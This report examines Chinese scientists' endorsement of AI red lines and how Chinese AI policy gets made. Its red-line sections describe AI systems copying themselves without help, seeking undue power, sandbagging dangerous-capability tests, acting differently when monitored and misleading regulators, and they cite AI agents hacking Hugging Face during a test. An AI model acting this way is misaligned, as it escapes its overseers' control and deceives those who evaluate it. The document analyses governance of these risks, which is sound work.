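# Chinese scientists' endorsement of AI red lines and their influence on state policy

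## How China makes AI policy and where scientists stand in it

Since 2023 a small group of senior Chinese computer scientists and policy scholars has signed international statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The signatories warn in some of these statements that AI could cause deaths on a vast scale or escape human control. The "Beijing consensus" of March 2024 names red lines for AI systems, and some of the group have since joined a call to prohibit superintelligence. Chinese leaders and ministries have come to use similar language over the same years. Xi Jinping, the country's leader, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and four months later the Communist Party's theory journal printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival.

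A red line, in this debate, is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should have, whatever the benefit. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, unlike misuse, in which a person controls the system and uses it to do harm.

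### Party and government

The Communist Party decides the direction of policy and the government administers it. The two form parallel hierarchies that reach from Beijing down to small towns, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). At every level the Party's leader outranks the government's, so a provincial Party secretary outranks the governor and a city's Party secretary outranks the mayor. Officials often hold posts in both hierarchies. Xi is General Secretary of the Party and President of the state, but his power comes from the Party post, and the presidency carries few responsibilities. His 2018 reorganisation of the bureaucracy strengthened the Party at the state's expense, as Lawrence (2021) notes in *China's Political System in Charts*.

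The Party's highest institution is the Central Committee, which has 205 members and meets at least once a year in a session called a "plenum". Twenty-three of its members sit on the Politburo, and seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, which makes the most important decisions. The Premier, who also sits on the Standing Committee, leads the State Council, the government's cabinet. The National People's Congress is the legislature.

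Below them, several agencies share responsibility for AI, and the lead agency has changed over time. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which steers research, coordinated the 2017 national AI plan. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took over from about 2020. The CAC is the internet regulator, both a government agency and the office of a Party commission, and its main concern is what people can read and post online. It wrote the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, gained influence after ChatGPT showed in late 2022 how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. When the final rules on generative AI came out in July 2023, the NDRC signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes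 signature order as one measure of an agency's influence, with budgets and careers depending on it.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industrial and commercial uses of AI, and supervises a think tank whose experts have helped the CAC. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-intelligence. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China abroad and led the Chinese side in AI talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024.

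These bodies compete with one another, so general claims about what China thinks are doubtful. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and tighter chip export controls on China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it fearmongering. Yet Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the wider Chinese policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright. Some of its influential members told them in conversation that they were interested in the idea.

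### How an idea becomes a rule

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced the contents of China's first AI rules back to the people who supplied them. He describes the policy process as a funnel with four layers, though ideas move back and forth between them. First, something changes in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT. Second, Xi's priorities and the Party's ideology determine whether the change counts as a problem, and of what kind. Third, scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over remedies. Fourth, the ministries turn some of those remedies into rules. As of 2023, Xi seemed to have stayed out of the drafting. State media often credit him with directing policy in other fields but had not done so for the AI rules, and Sheehan could often trace provisions to academics or think tanks.

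Scientists contribute to AI policy mainly by debating it. They can argue more freely about AI regulation than about most subjects, probably because it is technical and new, and ministries have not spent decades defending positions on it. But hardly anyone in the debate will contradict Xi's stated wishes.

Within those limits, outsiders have changed binding rules. Academics and journalists documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms imposed on food delivery workers, and the CAC put protections for such workers into its 2021 rules. In a larger case, the CAC published a draft in April 2023 that would have required developers of generative AI to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which nobody knows how to do. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, and the final version in July reflected many of them. But Baidu and other companies were quietly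 lobbying for the same changes, and the leadership badly wanted economic growth after a very weak 2022, so nobody can say how much of the result was due to the scholars.

### Why professors have the ear of officials

Technology executives often dominate the debate on AI policy in the United States. Sheehan (2024) writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Chinese executives are less inclined to argue in public and less able to shape the debate, and that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies and are the people officials consult as they develop policy.

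Part of the reason is that officials need technical help. When CAC staff first met companies to discuss their algorithms, the company representatives reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language. Scholars can provide that help without having a product to protect. Executives also had new reasons to keep quiet. In 2020 Xi decided to cancel Ant Group's stock market listing after Jack Ma, the founder of its sister company Alibaba, criticised the government, and regulators later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Other founders probably took this as a warning.

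Companies still influence policy at times. Tencent popularised the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted it in the title of its rules. Since DeepSeek released a model in early 2025 that rivalled the best American ones, the leadership has invited AI company founders to high-level Party meetings, so the professors' advantage may be shrinking.

Most of the prominent professors work for the state, at public universities or state research institutes. Chinese law places public universities under the leadership of their Party committees. The committee's secretary ranks above the university president, who usually serves as a deputy secretary. The Party's personnel agency, the Organization Department, assigns people to posts across the system. A university president who speaks about AI risk is therefore normally also a Party official, with better access to decision-makers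 than a foreign counterpart and more to lose by embarrassing them.

The Party also controls who gets a large audience. In January 2026 its main newspaper, *People's Daily*, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"), a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Peng and Zeng 2026). An editor had to want that conversation, so its publication shows that the subject was acceptable, but it does not show whether anyone in power agreed with Zeng.

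### Which texts count

Official statements about AI vary greatly in weight. The table ranks the main kinds by political authority, which differs from legal force. A speech by Xi influences what officials do more than any statute does, even though no court would enforce it.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it binds anyone to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech by Xi | The General Secretary | Officials must study it and act in line with it; companies gain no specific duty | Shanghai speech, July 2026 |
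| Central Committee decision | The Party's leadership | Party and government bodies must turn it into policy | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 |
| Law | The National People's Congress | Everyone within its scope must obey | A comprehensive AI law, so far only a proposal in mid-2025 |
| Ministry rule | The CAC, usually with other agencies | Companies within its scope must comply or face penalties | Generative AI measures, July 2023 |
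| Technical framework | A standards committee | Nobody, on its own; it contains recommendations | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 |
| Party-journal commentary | The journal's editors | Nobody | *Qiushi* commentary, November 2026 |

Xi's speeches set a direction. In 2018 he said that China must ensure AI is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable" (Sheehan's translation), and left the details to others. The response to a speech is largely study and repetition. After the Shanghai address, Chen Zhimin (陈志敏, 2026), in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* ("Three Paths by Which China Leads Global AI Governance"), told readers of *People's Daily* to study it deeply and put it into practice, then went through its points one at a time, but such articles do not oblige laboratories to test their models.

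China had no comprehensive AI law when Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) compiled their *China x AI Reference list*. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would prepare a draft, but the government later postponed the plan. Two groups of scholars have written their own drafts as suggestions, which foreign readers sometimes mistake for government bills. A law would rank above the ministry rules that now make up most of the country's AI regulation.

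Voluntary texts can matter more than their formal rank implies. TC260, the standards committee that issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, also wrote detailed technical standards for generative AI, which companies used as a guide to satisfy the CAC. A recommendation becomes a requirement in practice once a regulator starts to check for it. But a document with an impressive title may have little political backing. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry issued ethical norms for AI, which Sheehan classes as soft law from a single ministry, not as proof of what the Party's leaders believed.

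Commentaries in Party journals are the easiest texts to read too much into. In November 2026, the Party theory journal *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", a rapid runaway growth in its abilities. Qing Yuan also called for safety red lines that nobody may cross but named none, so the term is much looser there than in the scientists' statements. The article describes Xi's remarks as the fundamental guide to the whole subject, which makes its own authority subordinate to theirs.

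The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan considers the piece the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, and adds that others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Both readings could be right. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website (求是网, 2026) reprinted the passage in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face"). The editors evidently did not consider it a mistake, but neither publication committed any ministry to anything.

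Rank also matters because people lower down reword what comes from above. In the passage of the Shanghai speech that Chen quotes, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". The same day, the state news agency Xinhua (新华社) published a commentary on the speech, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) ("Let AI Steadily Increase the Well-being of All Humanity and Advance Human Civilisation"). The commentary repeats Xi's sentence almost word for word but changes the ending, so that the aim becomes AI that is *anquan kekong*, a phrase Xi had also used as the heading for this part of his speech. *Kekong* means "controllable", but *anquan* is harder to translate.

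### The trouble with *anquan*

*Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and Chinese officials apply it to very different worries. For example, the CAC requires companies to file an *anquan* self-assessment of certain algorithms. The CAC introduced these assessments mainly to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and material that infringed other people's rights, rather than to test for dangerous capabilities, as an English reader might assume.

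In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. In its decision, the Committee called for a system to supervise and regulate AI *anquan*. The Party's official English translation is "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Taken alone, the Chinese clause could equally be a call to guard against AI that escapes human control or to improve filters on what chatbots tell users about Taiwan.

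Sheehan interpreted the clause by its place in the decision. It appears in the part on national security, in a passage on public safety that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. The Central Committee dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded with confidence that the clause is not about content and that its drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind. He seems right to exclude censorship as the meaning, but the clause's position does not show whether the Central Committee was thinking of loss of control. An official Party explainer mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but made no explicit reference to catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A later opinion piece in *People's Daily* came much closer to the scientists' concerns, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and controllable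 large models.

Translation can hide the problem altogether, because the translator has to choose one English word or the other. Wagner and colleagues warn that official English texts sometimes differ significantly from the Chinese.

Shared vocabulary is therefore poor evidence of who influenced whom. The 2021 norms called for AI to always remain under human control, and Xi used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative two years later. The idea may have started with scholars on the expert committee and reached Xi. But the committee belonged to a ministry, its members knew what their superiors wanted to hear, and by 2023 officials everywhere were reacting to ChatGPT and to a foreign debate full of the same phrases.

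## What the statements say, from extinction warnings to a call for prohibition

Chinese scientists signed ten prominent international texts on advanced AI between March 2023 and mid-2026. The earliest were a request for a six-month pause and a one-sentence statement about extinction. Later texts made increasingly technical proposals for red lines, and one in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the demands did not become steadily stronger, and the latest text, from London, is narrower than most of those before it.

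### The warnings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped. GPT-4 was a convenient threshold because it was widely known, but OpenAI had kept its size secret, so outsiders could hardly have checked who was complying.

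Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement contains no instruction to anyone, so signing committed them to little.

The first statement with detailed demands came that October from a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the meeting, which became the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Nineteen people signed the statement, which appears in English and Chinese in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They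 wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also recommended "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system" and all its copies, but did not specify what those lines should be.

The Chinese version is slightly stronger than the English one. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will stay within the lines, while in Chinese they must (必须) prove it to get the regulators' approval (批准), which is closer to a licensing requirement.

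### The Beijing consensus

The second dialogue produced the missing list. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI, hosted it on 10 and 11 March 2024 with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute. FAR.AI describes the drafting only briefly in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On the first day, at the Aman Summer Palace hotel, the participants discussed research agendas and possible forms of regulation, then produced a consensus statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. Some of the statement's loose wording may be due to having only one day to agree on definitions, although organisers of such meetings often circulate drafts beforehand.

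Twenty-four people signed the statement, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Concordia also points out that the statement's English and Chinese titles differ. The English title is "Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence". The Chinese title, 北京AI安全国际共识, means "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus". It doesn't mention red lines, and its word for "safety", *anquan*, is ambiguous.

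IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" from misuse and loss of control. It compares preventing these risks to the scientific and diplomatic cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. It proposes five red lines and describes the list as incomplete.

Three of the five red lines, those on self-copying, cyberattack and deception, concern what a system is *able* to do, so a model could breach them without being used. The line on power-seeking concerns what a system does, and the one on weapons concerns the help that people get from it. In FAR.AI's summary, the scientists want to prohibit the development of any system that *can* seek power, which is a much broader ban than the one they signed.

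All five lines also have AI systems as their subject, and none sets a penalty for a person or company. Zeng Yi, one of the signatories, argues in a separate paper with Guan and colleagues that red lines against existential risk should constrain the actors behind advanced AI as well as the AI itself.

### Reading the five lines

The line on replication and improvement rules out any system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. A model crosses the line if it can take its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install them on another machine and start a second copy without help. Evaluators can test this on an isolated network by giving the model access to its own files and checking whether a working copy appears.

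Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University did roughly that in 2024, and called their paper *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. Systems built on open models from Meta and Alibaba made live copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. The researchers had approved the copying by telling the systems to do it, but gave them no assistance. The Beijing wording requires both approval and assistance, so on a literal reading the systems crossed the line. Someone who thinks the line is meant to ensure human permission would say they did not.

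"Improve" is even looser. A system that keeps notes on its own mistakes and one that trains a stronger successor both improve themselves in some sense. To test for the more serious kinds of self-improvement, evaluators can give models real machine-learning research problems and compare their results with those of human researchers. "Assistance" will cause more problems as models get better at such work. A company whose models do most of the research for the next model can point to a manager who approved it, and the drafters set no minimum for how much humans must contribute.

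"No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" is the vaguest of the five red lines. Power could mean money, computing capacity, passwords or sway over people. Almost any useful agent acquires some of these while doing its job, and a trading program exists to acquire money. This is presumably why the drafters wrote "unduly", but they did not define it. A workable reading would compare what the agent took with what its task needed. For example, an agent asked to repair one database would cross the line if it gave itself administrator rights over the whole network.

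Testers can build simulated workplaces that offer such extra rights and count how often a model takes them. A low count is weak evidence, because the model may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour. Influence is harder to test than access, because a chatbot that sways millions of people may be gaining influence only for its owner.

On weapons, the signatories rule out AI that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" weapons capable of mass killing. They also rule out AI that breaches the international conventions against biological and chemical arms. "Substantially" implies a comparison, which evaluators make in uplift studies. They give one group of volunteers an AI system and another only ordinary internet access, set both groups the same task and compare the results. The task has to be a harmless stand-in for the real one, and experts disagree about how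 much the results prove.

The result also depends on who the "actors" are. A model that explains standard laboratory technique may greatly help a beginner but hardly help a state weapons programme. "Design" is oddly narrow, since a terrorist group also has to produce and deliver a weapon. The drafters may have cited the conventions to fill that gap, because they cover production and stockpiling. But the conventions bind states, and the drafters did not explain how software could violate one.

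The line on cyberattack comes closest to a measurable standard. It covers any system that could "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Evaluators can build a replica of a company's network, have a model attack it and record how far it gets without human help. But the line gives no figure for "serious" and does not settle whether an attack is still autonomous when a person has chosen the target. A deeper objection is that the skills needed to break into a network are largely those needed to defend it, so a strict ban on the ability would deprive defenders of a tool.

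In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. Aguirre (2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, cited such incidents in *Statement* as proof that AI companies have lost control of their products. Whether the agents crossed the Beijing line depends partly on how much damage they did, but more on whether one judges them by their actions or their abilities. The wording favours abilities, so even a break-in that did little damage may be evidence of a crossing.

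The red line on deception covers only deception about the other four red lines. It rules out any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand its likelihood or capability to cross" one of them, so lying to a customer about a refund would not violate it. The standard example of a violation is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills. Researchers can look for this by training a model to hide an ability and then asking colleagues who haven't been told what it is to find it. They can also compare how a model behaves when it appears to be monitored and when it does not.

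The red line on deception does not require intent, so a model that misleads regulators through some quirk of the test would cross it. It covers only systems that mislead "consistently", which is lenient because a single undetected failure might be enough to do harm. Better wording would not solve the underlying problem that the more complete a deception is, the less likely anyone is to notice it. The reliability of tests for the other four red lines depends on how well evaluators can detect deception.

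### What the Beijing signatories asked for

The rest of the statement proposes how to enforce the red lines. Most urgently, it asks governments to "immediately" register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that they know what exists within their borders and can stop its spread. The signatories gave no numbers for the thresholds.

National regulators would then adopt common requirements, and an international audit would determine whether each country's rules met the standard. Access to global markets would depend on passing the audit. This is the document's most concrete sanction and the hardest to imagine in practice, because the countries with the most advanced AI would have to let outsiders judge their laws. The signatories also wanted multilateral institutions that could enforce the red lines and share the benefits of AI widely.

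Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. In practice they rely mainly on tests, and failing to find an ability in a test does not establish that the model lacks it.

Developers and government funders would also spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a figure the Ditchley signatories had already used. But Zhang Hongjiang, a signatory and BAAI's founding chairman, suggested 10% or 15% when he spoke for himself later that month, AI Safety in China reported.

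The Beijing statement omits one of Ditchley's demands, that governments be able to shut down a system and all its copies once it crosses a line. The nearest phrase is "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Executives of two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement, but Concordia AI noted in the same newsletter that the statement contains no binding requirements and that neither company had committed to any concrete measure.

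### From red lines to warning thresholds

In May 2024 Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. The paper, which had circulated in an early version since the month of the Ditchley meeting, makes the same request for a third of research budgets but does not list red lines. It proposes rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches particular capabilities, so that governments need not predict how fast AI will advance. For exceptionally capable systems, it calls on governments to be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy, demand security that could withstand state hackers, and halt development if worrying abilities appear.

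The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, applied this approach to the Beijing list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability that indicate a model may be near a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and states could require experts to approve it before the developer trained or released the model any further.

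The Venice signatories also conceded weaknesses in what they had agreed six months earlier. They wrote that scientists still needed to build further consensus on the red lines, and that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They therefore asked for global funds to pay for research into verification, so that one state could check another's claims about its AI without seeing the other's secrets. They also proposed an international body to bring national safety authorities together, joint contingency plans for emergencies, and a personal duty on AI engineers to protect the public, like a doctor's.

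At a conference in July 2024, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had already proposed a yellow line as a warning level before the red line. A year later his laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that uses this idea, and the laboratory tested 18 large models against it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* lists the framework's risk areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion. Four of the five Beijing lines have an obvious counterpart in this list. The exception is power-seeking, probably because it is so hard to define.

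The fourth dialogue met in Shanghai in July 2025. Its signatories kept much of the earlier content, but Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had placed the dangers mostly in the future, while the Shanghai signatories declared that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. They asked developers for assurances of safety, states for "global verifiable" red lines on behaviour, and funders for research into AI that is safe by design. An inspector can observe what a system does more easily than everything it might be able to do, so red lines on behaviour should be easier to verify than the three Beijing lines that concern ability.

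### A deadline, then a prohibition

Two organisations based in Europe, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines for AI "by the end of 2026" and to make them operational "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it.

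Unlike the Beijing group, the organisers endorse no particular lines and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats, but they offer examples on the campaign's website. Some would prohibit certain uses of AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others tighten the Beijing wording. The example on self-replication covers systems that can copy or "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation, which drops the puzzling requirement of assistance and excludes trivial improvements. The example on cyberattack includes finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Another example restates Ditchley's shutdown rule as a ban on developing systems that nobody could switch off immediately after losing control of them.

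The French version of the call has *accord politique international*, an international *political* agreement, where the English has only "an international agreement". A political agreement can be a declaration with no legal force, so the two versions set rather different standards for success.

A month later the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, whose demand is also a single sentence. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

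This prohibition differs in kind from a red line. The Beijing signatories would in principle allow an AI far more intelligent than any person, provided it crossed none of the five red lines. The 2025 statement would ban such an AI and leave less capable systems alone, even though a system well short of superintelligence could help someone make a weapon. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, while the 2025 prohibition has no timetable and would end only when both conditions hold.

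The conditions are open to dispute. Nobody has specified which scientists must agree, or how much dissent would prevent a consensus. "Public buy-in" could mean support from the public in a laboratory's own country or from people worldwide, and it would be hard to establish in a country without competitive elections. A developer could also deny that its next model counts as superintelligence until it had already built it. The statement does not name a body to decide these questions.

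### London and the return to nearer dangers

The fifth dialogue produced the London Declaration in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a three-day meeting about preventing attacks that use AI. The signatories warn that within a year, groups with minimal technical skill will gain access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states have had until now, and that biological misuse will soon follow. They want states to recognise the spread of these capabilities as a common threat and coordinate to prevent it. Their priorities are to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and improve evaluation methods.

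The statement lists loss of control as one of the "broader set of challenges ahead", for which events in cybersecurity should serve as a warning. Loss of control had been more prominent at Shanghai. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin all signed, but that is not evidence that they had stopped worrying about it, since Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had endorsed the prohibition on superintelligence only months before. A narrower text may simply have a better chance with governments, because every state fears terrorists and criminals. The Hugging Face incident that summer blurred the distinction between criminal attacks and loss of control, because the attackers were AI agents that no criminal group directed.

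The table compares the ten texts by what their signatories demanded.

| Text | Warn | Research | Set limits | Prohibit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control of civilisation | Shared safety protocols | Outside audits | Training beyond GPT-4, for at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | No demand | No demand | No demand |
| IDAIS Ditchley, October 2023 | Existential risk in coming decades | A third of research budgets | Registration, audits, unspecified red lines | Systems that cross a line |
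| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophe within our lifetimes | A third of research budgets | Five red lines, registration, market access | Systems that cross a line |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | Irreversible loss of control | A third of research budgets | Licensing, rules that tighten with capability | Development, if worrying abilities appear |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe that could come at any time | Global funds for safety and verification | Warning thresholds, safety cases | In the longer term, models that risk global catastrophe |
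| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception already visible | AI that is safe by design | Safety assurances | Behaviour beyond verifiable red lines |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Pandemics, manipulation, loss of control | No demand | International agreement by the end of 2026 | Whatever governments agree on |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Disempowerment, extinction | No demand | Two conditions for lifting the ban | Development of superintelligence |
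| IDAIS London, 2026 | Cyberattack within a year, then biological misuse | Better evaluation | Stronger safeguards on frontier models | No demand |

### Where the 2026 deadline stands

In early December 2026 governments have no agreement on AI red lines, and none is close. The organisers' timetable was always more modest than their appeal. In *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, they hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at the Delhi AI summit in February and define others at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement would only open negotiations on a treaty.

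In their first six workshops, experts and diplomats kept arriving at the same six subjects: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Wording is harder to agree on. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) proposes red lines in seven areas, but states that they had notable support among the participants, not full consensus.

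The closest thing to an intergovernmental response came on 22 September 2026, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds, but they did not say what the thresholds should be. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

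The UN's schedule now runs past the scientists' deadline for red lines. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, count the UN forum among the parts of AI diplomacy that are advancing, but it does not meet again until May 2027. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. If they meet his target, the framework will arrive about eleven months after the scientists' deadline.

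## Who signed, who did not, and what a signature means in China

Of the 24 people who signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, 13 worked in China. In October 2025, at least two of the 13, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named both among the first 800 or so signatories. Others of the 13 may have signed too, because the statement stayed open and now has more than 71,000 signatures.

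The table covers nine of the 13 people and eight of the ten texts. The columns from Ditchley to Shanghai are based on the signature lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and "No" means the person is not on the list. A dash means a signature is unconfirmed.

| Signatory | Pause letter, 2023 | Extinction, 2023 | Ditchley, 2023 | Beijing red lines, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | Prohibition, 2025 | London, 2026 |
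|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua | – | – | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Fu Ying, former diplomat | – | – | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | – |
| Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI founding chairman | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | – |
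| Huang Tiejun, BAAI chairman | Yes | – | No | Yes | No | No | – | – |
| Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI director | – | – | No | Yes | Yes | No | – | – |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu AI chief executive | – | – | No | Yes | No | No | – | – |

It is unclear whether Zhang Ya-Qin signed the Venice statement. IDAIS lists him as a signatory in its participant directory but not under the statement itself. It also names him among the scientists who met there, so the omission may be a slip. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction, had few Chinese signatories at first. TechNode counted three among more than 370: Zeng Yi, and Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, both of Tsinghua.

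Only five of the 13 signed again in Shanghai in July 2025. The other eight did not necessarily change their minds. Two Shanghai institutes had replaced BAAI as local hosts, which may explain why none of the three BAAI leaders signed, although Huang had not signed in Venice either. Zhipu's chief executive did not sign in Venice, but its chief scientist, Tang Jie, did.

Ten other people based in China signed in Shanghai. They included Pan Xudong, who ran the self-copying experiments at Fudan, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun. Two others, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work for the industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Of the signatories on all four lists, they come closest to being current Chinese officials, and they endorsed the claim that some current systems already undermine human control.

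### Yao and the Tsinghua circle

Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and gave up his American citizenship in 2017. In June 2024, three months after he signed the Beijing red lines, Xi wrote to him, praising his two decades of teaching and encouraging him to keep training scientists. The letter is strong evidence of Yao's standing, but it concerned education and research, so it does not indicate that Xi shared his fears. Still, Xi is unlikely to have honoured him publicly if the red lines had caused serious offence.

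A month later Yao spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the government's showcase for the industry, which several ministries co-host. He described three kinds of danger: AI makes existing problems of data and network security harder to manage, could disrupt society quickly (for example, through mass unemployment), and could threaten human survival. In June 2025 he warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample.

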